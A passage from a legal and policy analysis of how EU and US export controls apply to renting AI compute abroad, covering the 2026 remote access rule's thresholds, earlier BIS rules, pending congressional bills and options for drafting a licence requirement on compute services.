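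"Supply" must mean more than purchase and sale, or the legislators would not have needed the word. Leases and loans are obvious candidates. If the agent arranged for a Malaysian company to lease servers to a Chinese factory and ship them there, she would be brokering a supply even though nobody bought anything. One could go further and argue that computing capacity also reaches China, because the customer controls the chips from there and may find little practical difference between using a server in the next room and using one in Malaysia.

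However, the definition refers to the supply of *items* from one country to another, and only data goes from Malaysia to China, not the chips. The definition also covers buying or selling items located in one third country "for their transfer to another third country", which again suggests movement. So does the licensing procedure, in which the applicant states where the items are and gives the exact location of the end user. An agent who arranged a rental would have to explain that the items would not move.

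The argument against treating the rental as brokering is much stronger than the argument for it. The EU-wide brokering control would therefore not apply to the agent, even if an authority told her that the Chinese customer was designing nuclear missiles. It would apply if the deal also included sending listed software from Malaysia to China, because software is a dual-use item and can be supplied over the internet.

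She might also come under the rules on technical assistance if she did more than arrange the deal. Clients often want an agent to recommend a configuration, and advice on how many chips a job needs and how to connect them is technical advice related to those chips. She would need an authorisation to give it only if the chips were on the list, the authority had informed her of a forbidden use and no exception applied. German law may go further than the EU rules.

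An American agent working from the same office in Germany would have less freedom. If she knew that the capacity was for a missile project in China, section 744.6 would cover her contract with the customer, whatever "supply" means, because the contract would be a service that may assist the project. The ITAR's brokering rules would still not apply unless the deal involved defence articles or services.

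If the customer were a company in Moscow, the agent would probably need an authorisation whatever the purpose, because the sanctions on Russia also cover brokering a GPU rental.

### Which facts change the results?

The type of service makes little difference to whether a provider needs permission. If the provider in case A ran the laboratory's training job as well as renting it the chips, it would still need no authorisation, because the laboratory has no known military link. The engineers in case C would still need a licence if they only rented out bare capacity. The distinction between renting and helping matters mainly in case B, and only because every other test there is met or nearly met.

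What people know about the purpose matters much more. The engineers in case C would need no licence if they reasonably believed they were training a model for a supermarket. The provider in case A would have to notify its authority if it became aware of a nuclear missile project, provided the chips were listed and the rental counted as assistance. Case D is the main exception, because the agent's knowledge would not help an authority that cannot show a supply between two countries.

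This means the controls fall hardest on the wrong providers. A company that works closely with its customers is more likely to learn something that obliges it to stop, while one that rents out 2,000 chips and asks little may never learn enough for the rules to apply. BIS has tried to narrow this gap for advanced chips by recommending checks on new customers. According to A&O Shearman, sellers should check whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022, who ultimately owns it, and whether its line of business fits the order. They should also ask the customer to certify that it will not use the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Skipping these checks is not itself a violation, but BIS could use it as evidence that a seller avoided learning the facts. The checks would expose a shell company fairly quickly, but an established civilian laboratory with a secret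 missile contract would pass most of them and could sign the certificate falsely.

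## How does the US rule of November 2026 reach rented compute through the chips?

Since 19 November 2026, a cloud provider may need a US licence to serve a Chinese company with no known military links. Under section 744.24, which BIS added to the EAR in its remote access rule, the requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered and how much compute the customer gets. The EU provider in case A, which rents 2,000 advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory, needs no authorisation under EU law but may now need a US licence, even though it employs no Americans.

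BIS reaches rented compute by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips to a data centre, in almost any country, that sells a lot of compute to companies from countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not make the rental itself a controlled activity. A company needs the licence to send the chips to the data centre, just as it would to send them directly to the laboratory.

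### Which transactions need a licence?

An export takes chips out of the United States, and a re-export takes them from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes their end use or end user within one foreign country. Under the new section, each of these needs a licence if the person responsible knows that the chips are destined for a data centre that will provide, in BIS's words, "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. Those are companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP. (BIS writes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" throughout the rule, following Executive Order 14434.)

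The word "indirect" matters because many cloud operators sell capacity to resellers. An operator in Japan that supplies a Singapore reseller has to consider who the reseller's customers are.

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in entry 4A090. It also covers related products listed elsewhere because of their encryption functions, and associated software and technology.

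Knowledge has its usual broad meaning in the EAR. But a company's headquarters is usually public, so its location is much easier to establish than the facts a US person has to know under section 744.6, which concern a weapon or a military intelligence body. BIS also requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A Chinese minority shareholder in a Singapore company should therefore prompt questions, though it does not by itself mean the company has a Chinese parent.

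A foreign server maker cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own machines. Normally, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value (the de minimis level). Morrison Foerster explains that sellers cannot rely on this exemption when they know of a use that section 744.24 restricts. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which brings many foreign-made chips under the EAR because their makers used American technology. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies design.

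### How many chips does the threshold allow?

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. If the 2,000 chips in case A were H100s, they would total 31.6 million TPP, well above the threshold.

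Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, each of which performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and therefore scores 60,000. The whole rack scores about 4.3 million, so two racks stay below the threshold and three exceed it.

TPP uses whichever bit length gives a chip its highest score, so comparing chips by TPP can be misleading. A GPU in the new rack scores nearly four times as high as an H100 but is only about two and a half times as fast at 8-bit work. A customer whose training job needs 8-bit numbers therefore gets less useful compute from 12 million TPP of the newer chips than from the same TPP of H100s.

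The threshold also measures computing speed rather than total computing. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years gets far more computing than one that rents 1,000 for a week, yet only the one-week rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

Law firms describe the counting slightly differently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to supplying that much compute to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. No customer comes close to the threshold, but together they get 15.8 million TPP. The word "aggregate" in the threshold and the aim of limiting what a data centre supplies both favour adding the customers' compute together, and a cautious operator would do so.

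BIS also adds up the compute in linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in Osaka and another 400 in Tokyo would be below the threshold at each site, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

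The customer could therefore get round the rule fairly simply by renting 400 chips from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 2,000, without any data centre exceeding the threshold. Training one large model across five separate sites would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running copies of a finished model at each site would be much easier.

### How can a chip change use without moving?

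A data centre can buy chips to serve local customers and sign a Chinese customer two years later. Although the chips have not moved, BIS treats the new end use as an in-country transfer. The owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a licence, even if that company was not party to the original sale.

BIS used the same theory in its May 2025 statement on AI training, but only where the provider knew of a connection with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The new section defines the end use by where the customer is headquartered and how much compute is involved. Because the section is a regulation, BIS no longer has to rely on guidance to explain why a new customer changes what the chips are for.

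The theory is still somewhat strained. An operator could argue that its use of the chips has not changed, because it ran a cloud service on them both before and after the Chinese customer arrived. That argument would have been fairly good under the old regulations, but it is much weaker now that supplying significant compute to these customers is an end use in its own right.

A data centre that was already providing a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is apparently not enough, so the operator also depends on BIS to decide in time. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day concession for some shipments that were already on their way.

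If the chips arrived in 2025 and the customer has used them continuously since then, it is hard to identify any export, re-export or transfer after the rule took effect. BIS may therefore have trouble treating the continued service as a violation. It can more easily penalize the operator by denying it new chips, which may be the more serious threat to a growing cloud company.

### What does BIS allow?

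The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent 3,000 H100s in Tokyo to predict what its customers will buy next.

BIS made most of the section depend on facts that a provider can check, but this exemption depends on what the customer runs, which the provider often can't check. The shopping site could use the same chips to train a language model at night. The provider could ask the site to certify that it won't, and could look for obvious warning signs, but would have little direct evidence.

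BIS reviews other applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that it generally applies to deliveries of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The section therefore works as a ban only if BIS chooses to deny these applications. BIS could, for example, approve a rental to a Chinese car maker and attach conditions on who may use the chips.

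A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. This exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to consider section 744.24 before renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer.

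BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with consequences that include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List. A government that wants to keep its data centre industry therefore has a reason to supervise operators itself, even if its own law allows them to rent compute to anyone. Import restrictions would be an unusually blunt response, because they could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with cloud computing.

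### What follows from regulating the chip?

Regulating through the chips helps BIS mainly because its power over items, unlike its power over support, extends to foreign operators and ordinary commercial uses. A Japanese company that rents Nvidia chips in Osaka to a Chinese supermarket chain can therefore need a licence even if no American takes part and the chain uses the chips only to forecast demand for food. BIS did not have to argue that the activity "could involve" support for a weapon, as it did when it restricted Americans' work in Chinese chip factories.

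The same approach leaves out compute that does not depend on an item subject to the EAR. Section 744.24 would not cover a provider whose chips were designed and made without American technology, although BIS's broad view of Chinese AI chips might make it hard to be sure which chips meet that description. The section also leaves out skilled help given without the provider's hardware. If a Japanese engineer spent six months tuning a Chinese company's model on the company's own chips in Shanghai, the rule would not apply to her work.

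It is less clear whether the restrictions cover data centres in the United States. BIS describes the restrictions in one place as applying to shipments "to overseas data centers" and in another as covering "data centers, wherever located". The broader phrase could include a data centre in Virginia.

The rest of the text makes that reading unlikely. "Wherever located" describes where the chips will be used, but a company needs a licence only if it exports, re-exports or transfers them. A sale from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, because an in-country transfer must occur within a foreign country. When BIS explains later changes of use, it also refers only to an overseas data centre. The statute supports this interpretation too, since the power BIS relies on covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items.

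Section 744.24 therefore does not appear to require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips that never left the United States. Wiley similarly concludes that BIS has materially narrowed, but not overturned, its earlier position that providing compute is not an export. American providers must still comply with section 744.6 if they know their service would support a weapon or a military intelligence user.

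"Wherever located" might still matter for a company that links an American data centre to a foreign one. If it exports chips to Toronto to join a cluster in Virginia, the compute that both sites supply to Chinese customers could count towards the threshold. BIS would then require a licence for the shipment to Toronto partly because of the compute supplied to Chinese customers from Virginia.

This result is odd for a rule about access to compute. The section would not stop a Chinese developer that loses access to 1,000 rented chips in Osaka from renting 1,000 in Virginia and training the same model. The US government may worry less about rentals in Virginia because it can investigate a provider there more easily.

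### Did earlier deployments already need a licence?

BIS also comments in the rule on the legal status of data centres that gave companies from D:5 countries and Macau remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these statements contestable. If such a deployment already needed a licence, the companies that supplied or operated it may have broken the law, and the 90-day period would not obviously excuse them.

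BIS's best argument starts with a November 2023 licence requirement for chips delivered to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, even at addresses elsewhere. Exporters later asked whether this requirement still applied, because BIS had moved part of it into a section that the AI Diffusion Rule had amended, and then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

BIS said that it had not, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. BIS described the requirement as applying when chips are "for" entities headquartered in these places. A chip delivered to a Malaysian landlord could arguably be "for" a Chinese company if the landlord had ordered it for that company's exclusive use.

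The guidance also told "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise complied with the EAR that, until further notice, it did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, pointed out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The guidance therefore reduced the immediate risk of a shutdown but did not settle whether the original deliveries were lawful. BIS also directed readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

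Operators can point to BIS's 2009 letter. Wiley's account supports them, stating that US export controls before the new rule did not stop data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would need a licence. BIS also calls the restrictions on remote supply "new" and a "logical extension" of existing controls, which helps operators because an agency does not normally need to extend a control to something it already covers.

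The answer probably depends on the deployment. A seller that knew an entire Malaysian data centre was being built for one Chinese company has reason to worry about BIS's argument, particularly if that company chose the chips and controlled the site. An operator that bought chips for general use and later rented some of them to Chinese customers has a much better defence, unless it knew of a military or weapons use. BIS would weaken its case by treating both as obvious violations, since its published advice had not clearly distinguished between them.

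### Why did the Diffusion Rule focus on the trained model?

BIS had tried a different item-based approach in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and special authorisations for some data centres. It also added the weights of certain models to the Commerce Control List, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

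To see how this could affect a rental, suppose a foreign developer uses a data centre in Virginia:

1. The developer trains a model that is large enough to fall under 4E091. Its weights are a controlled item, and they are in the United States.
2. If the developer downloads the weights to its own country, they leave the United States, which is an export.
3. The cloud provider usually cannot tell whether the developer intends to do this. BIS therefore presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of a model.

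The provider's service mattered because of what it was likely to produce, so BIS could reach chips in American data centres, which section 744.24 does not appear to do. But the provider had to estimate how large a model the customer would train and whether the customer would publish it. BIS's presumption also fitted badly with its 2009 letter, where it said the provider is generally not the exporter of a customer's results.

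The approach would also have missed much valuable use of the chips. A company could run an existing model on thousands of GPUs without creating new weights, and the entry did not cover developers that published their weights. Section 744.24 covers both cases if the chips are abroad and the customer gets enough compute.

A cluster at the new rule's threshold of 12 million TPP can perform at most 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second (12 million divided by 8, in trillions). At that speed, it would need more than two years to reach the 4E091 threshold of 10^26 operations, even if the chips never waited for data. The new rule therefore covers customers that could not have trained a model large enough for 4E091 in any reasonable time.

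Most companies would have had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS abandoned the rule that month, so the presumption was never tested in practice.

### Does the H200 rule restrict remote users?

The rule reaches rented compute through conditions on the chip seller's licence application. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for some exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with about the same TPP as the H100.

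Applicants have to show, among other things, that the exports will not delay orders from American customers. The total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau can be no more than half of the amount shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check the chips' performance. Several other conditions concern people who will use the chips remotely:

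- The buyer has to check its customers and keep out military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and certain listed parties.
- The applicant has to give BIS a list of intended IaaS users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, including users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer models trained on them to end users that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
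- It must not give a barred user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

These conditions regulate a cloud service inside China in some detail. The restriction on transferring models achieves part of what BIS wanted from the Diffusion Rule, without putting the models on a control list. The restriction covers models of any size, because the seller accepts it as a condition of exporting the chips.

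The weakness is that an American exporter has to vouch for what a Chinese cloud company will do. The exporter can collect a customer list and a promise, but it cannot easily see whether an army research institute later uses another customer's account. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. Shipment figures would be much easier to check than who logs in to a data centre in Shenzhen.

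The January and November rules also treat similar access differently. Suppose a Chinese retailer wants 1,000 H200s to train a chatbot. Under the January rule, BIS would review an export to the retailer in China case by case, provided the seller met the conditions. It would presumptively deny an export of the same chips to the retailer's subsidiary in Singapore. If the retailer instead rented them from a Singapore operator, BIS would again apply case-by-case review under section 744.24, though the chips would need a licence to enter Singapore anyway. These preferences are strange, since BIS can probably inspect a data centre in Singapore more easily than one in China.

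| | AI Diffusion Rule | H200 rule | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it affects rented compute | Cloud training may create a controlled model that leaves the country | The chip seller accepts conditions on the buyer's remote users | Chips abroad may serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau |
| Size test | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Less than 21,000 TPP per chip, to qualify for case-by-case review | More than 12,000,000 TPP of compute supplied |
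| Does it cover running an existing model? | Not through the presumption about training | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover rental in a US data centre? | Yes, if the training is likely to lead to a controlled export | No | Apparently not |

### The case for and against the new rule

The government argues that remote access had made the controls on shipments too easy to avoid. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing restrictions on the chips. In the rule, BIS argues that companies could use remotely accessed compute to train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

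The argument about avoidance is strong, because renting let a company use chips that BIS could have stopped it from buying. The argument about weapons is weaker for any particular customer, because the rule covers supermarkets and hospitals as well as companies that work for the army. Supporters can answer that the government in Beijing could later obtain a civilian company's model, and that providers are bad at detecting military customers. Those are reasons to control compute by nationality, although doing so affects many people who pose no threat.

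Politics also influenced the timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Before the rule was released, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department push back against its critics.

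The drafting process also drew criticism. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS runs the licensing system and will have to apply definitions that others drafted. This may help to explain why the text is inconsistent about where a data centre has to be, although agencies also write unclear rules on their own.

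BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important to companies. These details could decide whether an operator with 700 H100s serving Chinese customers must apply for a licence to add another 100.

The rule may do the most harm in South-East Asia, where data centre companies had been expanding quickly. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore was assessing the rule's impact and that the rule could end the region's data centre boom. An operator there may need a licence to buy chips and then face further restrictions on selling their capacity to Chinese customers. An American competitor nearby must still comply with section 744.24, but it is exempt from the country requirement and so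 can buy chips more easily. Governments in the region could reasonably see this as favouring American cloud companies, even if BIS's only concern is where the chips end up.

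## What would a licence requirement on the compute service itself have to say?

A government could require a licence for the rental itself, whether or not any chips moved. The United States already has drafts of parts of such a law. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let BIS control remote access to chips, and BIS proposed in 2024 that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Neither sets a limit on how much compute a provider may rent to a particular customer without permission. Anyone drafting a complete requirement would have to set that limit, but could take much of the other wording from the laws on technical assistance, brokering, US persons and sanctions.

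### What would the Remote Access Security Act change?

ECRA lets the President control exports and transfers of items, and a short list of activities by US persons. The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add a separate power to control foreign persons' remote access to items under US jurisdiction. Unlike the power on which section 744.6 is based, this power would not be limited to weapons and foreign government services.

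The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to such an item from a different location through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

This is very broad. It covers chips in Virginia as well as in Osaka, so BIS could use it to control rentals that the November 2026 rule does not appear to reach. It also covers more than rentals, since an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to her own company's server in Japan has remote access to it. "Items" include software, and a "foreign person" could be a Canadian. Only the Secretary's judgement about risk would keep the control to a reasonable scope.

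The definition also requires that the access be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". These words are oddly placed because they describe the access, which is always purposeful when a customer logs in to rented chips. The drafters were probably thinking of a provider that carelessly lets in a barred customer. Under the bill, the definition does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime, so negligence would matter mainly for civil penalties.

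Most of the rest of the House bill adds remote access to ECRA's existing licensing and enforcement provisions. BIS could then issue licences for remote access and penalise violations, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. But no one would have to apply for a licence until BIS wrote regulations requiring it. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, how the regulations address it and how they may affect the economy, but the committees would have no veto.

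The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Huizenga summed up the argument for it: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*, a bill-tracking page. The same committee had received an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2024), in September 2024. In June 2026 the sponsor, Michael Lawler, tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. In mid-November, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), still described the bill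 only as having passed the House.

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, argues that the bill would stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to reach what they cannot acquire physically. BIS has done part of this without the bill since November. The bill would add power over American data centres and spare BIS the need to argue that a chip has been "transferred" when its owner signs a new customer.

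### How is the Senate's version narrower?

Four senators from both parties introduced their own bill under the same name, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It would amend ECRA in much the same places but defines remote access far more tightly.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
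| Service | Any network connection | IaaS |
| Customer | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; organisations located or headquartered there, or with an ultimate parent there; people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Customer's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk from using the item | "Could pose" a serious risk | "Has demonstrated" a serious risk |
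| Duration | No end date | Ends after ten years |

The Senate bill's test of risk could cause BIS the most trouble. The examples of risk include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, attacks computer systems automatically, or evades human control by deception. They also include using spyware or biometric tools to violate human rights. If a risk must already have been demonstrated, the Secretary may have to wait for evidence of harm before controlling access to a new chip. The House wording lets the Secretary act on a forecast, as BIS did with chip factories in China.

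The Senate bill uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), under which the customer runs its own software. A provider whose staff take a customer's data and return a trained model may therefore not be selling IaaS. EU controls on technical assistance have roughly the opposite problem, since they clearly cover the staff's help but may not cover renting out compute without such help.

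According to the Congressional Record, Representative Baumgartner told the House that its bill was limited to "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries, including Hong Kong and Macau. But that is the Senate bill's definition of the customer, and the House text has no such limit. If Congress enacted the House text, a court would be unlikely to let one speech override its plain words.

### What have lawmakers proposed short of a licence?

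The other proposals concern information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), introduced in June and referred to the Judiciary Committee, would add exceptions to the privacy law that restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. A provider that suspects a customer of working for a Chinese weapons laboratory now takes a legal risk if it gives the customer's records to the government. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

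In the same press release, the bill's co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, says it would require providers to verify their users' identities. That does not match the rest of the release or the bill's official title, which refers only to "exceptions for notifications". The bill is better understood as permitting providers to report customers. Permission alone may produce few reports, because a provider that reports a customer is likely to lose that customer's business. A law that made reporting compulsory would still have to deal with the same privacy rules.

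On 29 January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed compulsory duties for American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and their foreign resellers. It presented the plan mainly as a defence against foreign cyberattacks (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). Providers and resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of those customers' beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2024). The Commerce Secretary could also exempt some customers and place prohibitions or conditions on others from particular countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024).

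The proposal's other main requirement was that providers report certain training runs. A provider would have to tell the government when it knew of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted or could result in the training of a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. Changing an existing arrangement could also trigger a report, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles. The report would have to identify the foreign person and give information about the training run, according to another summary on the site.

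Lawyers saw practical problems with this. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* pointed out that providers would have to work out for themselves whether a customer might be training such a model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned of significant monitoring obligations and noted that the definition of IaaS also covered proxy services and the systems that turn website names into network addresses. Proxy services are not used to train large models, though including these services makes some sense in a rule about hackers.

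The proposal has since lost part of its legal basis. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it rested on Order 13984 of 2021, an executive order on cyberattacks, and parts of Order 14110 of 2023, an executive order on AI. A new president revoked the AI order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. In March 2025, a presidential notice continued the national emergency behind the cyber order and listed that order among the measures taken under that emergency. BIS could therefore still try to finalise the identity-check requirement, but it would need another legal basis for the reports on training runs.

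Egan and Heim had suggested a more selective version in 2023, a know-your-customer scheme limited to large sellers of AI compute. Under it, a small firm renting out web servers would not have to verify its customers. In a 2024 study of governing through the cloud, Heim and others saw providers as record keepers and verifiers. They also saw them as enforcers that could cut off a customer who broke the rules, and a licence requirement would give providers a rule to enforce.

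### Which service should the law name?

A drafter could start from the EU's sanctions on Russia, which cover "access to graphic processing unit-accelerated computing". That wording describes what the customer buys, so it applies whether the provider calls the service a rental, a platform or a supercomputer. It would need a minimum performance threshold, and it should refer to listed chips instead of graphics processing units (GPUs), since some AI chips are not GPUs. This is a better starting point than defining the service very widely, as the House did, and relying on regulations to narrow it. A wide definition would keep new business models within the law, but providers would have little idea of their obligations until the regulations appeared.

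The law would also have to cover skilled help. The EU's definition of technical assistance already includes support, advice and training, so a drafter could add help with setting up, running or tuning a job on those chips. Otherwise, a provider might rent a customer less than the permitted amount of compute and sell it extensive expertise. The drafter would then have to decide whether a five-minute call about a frozen job needs its own licence. Article 8's exception for the minimum help needed to operate an authorised item suggests that a licence for the rental should cover routine support.

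### Should the limit be on capacity or on total computation?

Capacity is the number of chips a customer can use at one time, weighted by their speed. Total computation is the number of operations the chips perform over the whole job. For example, a customer might rent 760 H100s, which is roughly the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November rule, and train a model on them for 90 days.

1. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. Together, 760 of them can perform 7.6 × 10^17.
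2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the whole job takes roughly 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model.

Suppose a law requires a licence when one provider supplies a customer with more than 700 H100s at once or more than 10^24 operations in twelve months. Both numbers are invented to illustrate how the two limits differ.

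| Arrangement, at 40% utilisation | Operations at each provider | Capacity limit (700 H100s) | Total limit (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s for 90 days at one provider | 2.4 × 10^24 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 190 H100s at each of four providers for 90 days | 5.9 × 10^23 | No licence | No licence |
| 760 H100s for 30 days at each of three providers in turn | 7.9 × 10^23 | Licence needed | No licence |
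| 100 H100s for a year at one provider | 1.3 × 10^24 | No licence | Licence needed after about 290 days |

The customer can easily avoid the total limit by changing providers every month. It saves the unfinished model, copies it to the next data centre and carries on with the same number of chips. To avoid the capacity limit, it has to use several data centres at once, which is a serious handicap when training one large model but not when running copies of a finished one.

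On the other hand, the total limit catches a customer who runs 100 chips all year, whether for something important or just for a translation service. It is also the better measure of how much computing has gone into a model. Capacity still seems the better trigger for a licence requirement aimed at large training jobs, mostly because customers cannot avoid it by moving between providers.

A provider has to be able to apply either measure without looking inside the customer's job. It cannot easily tell whether utilisation was 40% or 25%, but its invoices show how many chips it supplied and for how long, which in the example comes to about 1.64 million chip-hours. A law that limits total operations should therefore count the chips as if they had run at full speed, which gives 5.9 × 10^24 operations here, and set the limit higher to match. The provider would then need no access to the customer's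 code or data, which answers much of the privacy objection.

Capacity needs a definition too, because cloud customers add and drop chips as demand changes. An online shop that uses 500 H100s all year might need 800 for one weekend in November. A limit on the number of chips rented at any moment would require a licence for that weekend, while a limit on the monthly average would not. But a monthly average would also let a customer rent 2,000 chips for a week without a licence, so a drafter might allow short peaks only up to a second, higher limit.

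Neither limit stops a customer that rents 190 chips from each of four providers. The drafter can address this by setting a lower threshold for reporting than for licensing. If providers had to report customers with more than 150 H100s, the authority would receive four reports on the same company and could add them up to 760 chips. It could then tell all four providers that they need a licence to continue. This works only if the reports identify the company behind each account and all four providers have to report to that authority.

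### Which customers, and what must the provider know about them?

The House bill's term "foreign person" would be far too wide for a licence requirement, since it includes most customers of a typical European or Japanese cloud provider. The Senate bill and the November rule both base their test on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A drafter should use that test and add the sanctions phrase "directly or indirectly" to cover resellers and front companies. The 2024 proposal's phrase "by, for, or on behalf of" would similarly cover an employee who opens an account in her own name.

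It is harder to decide which individuals the requirement should cover. The Senate bill covers people "subject to the jurisdiction" of the listed governments, which might include a Chinese student in Toronto. Checking customers' nationality would be intrusive and would affect many people with no connection to the problem. The EU's sanctions on computing services don't cover individuals. A law that applies only above a capacity limit could also exclude them with little loss, since few individuals can afford hundreds of H100s, but it would have to cover people who rent for a company.

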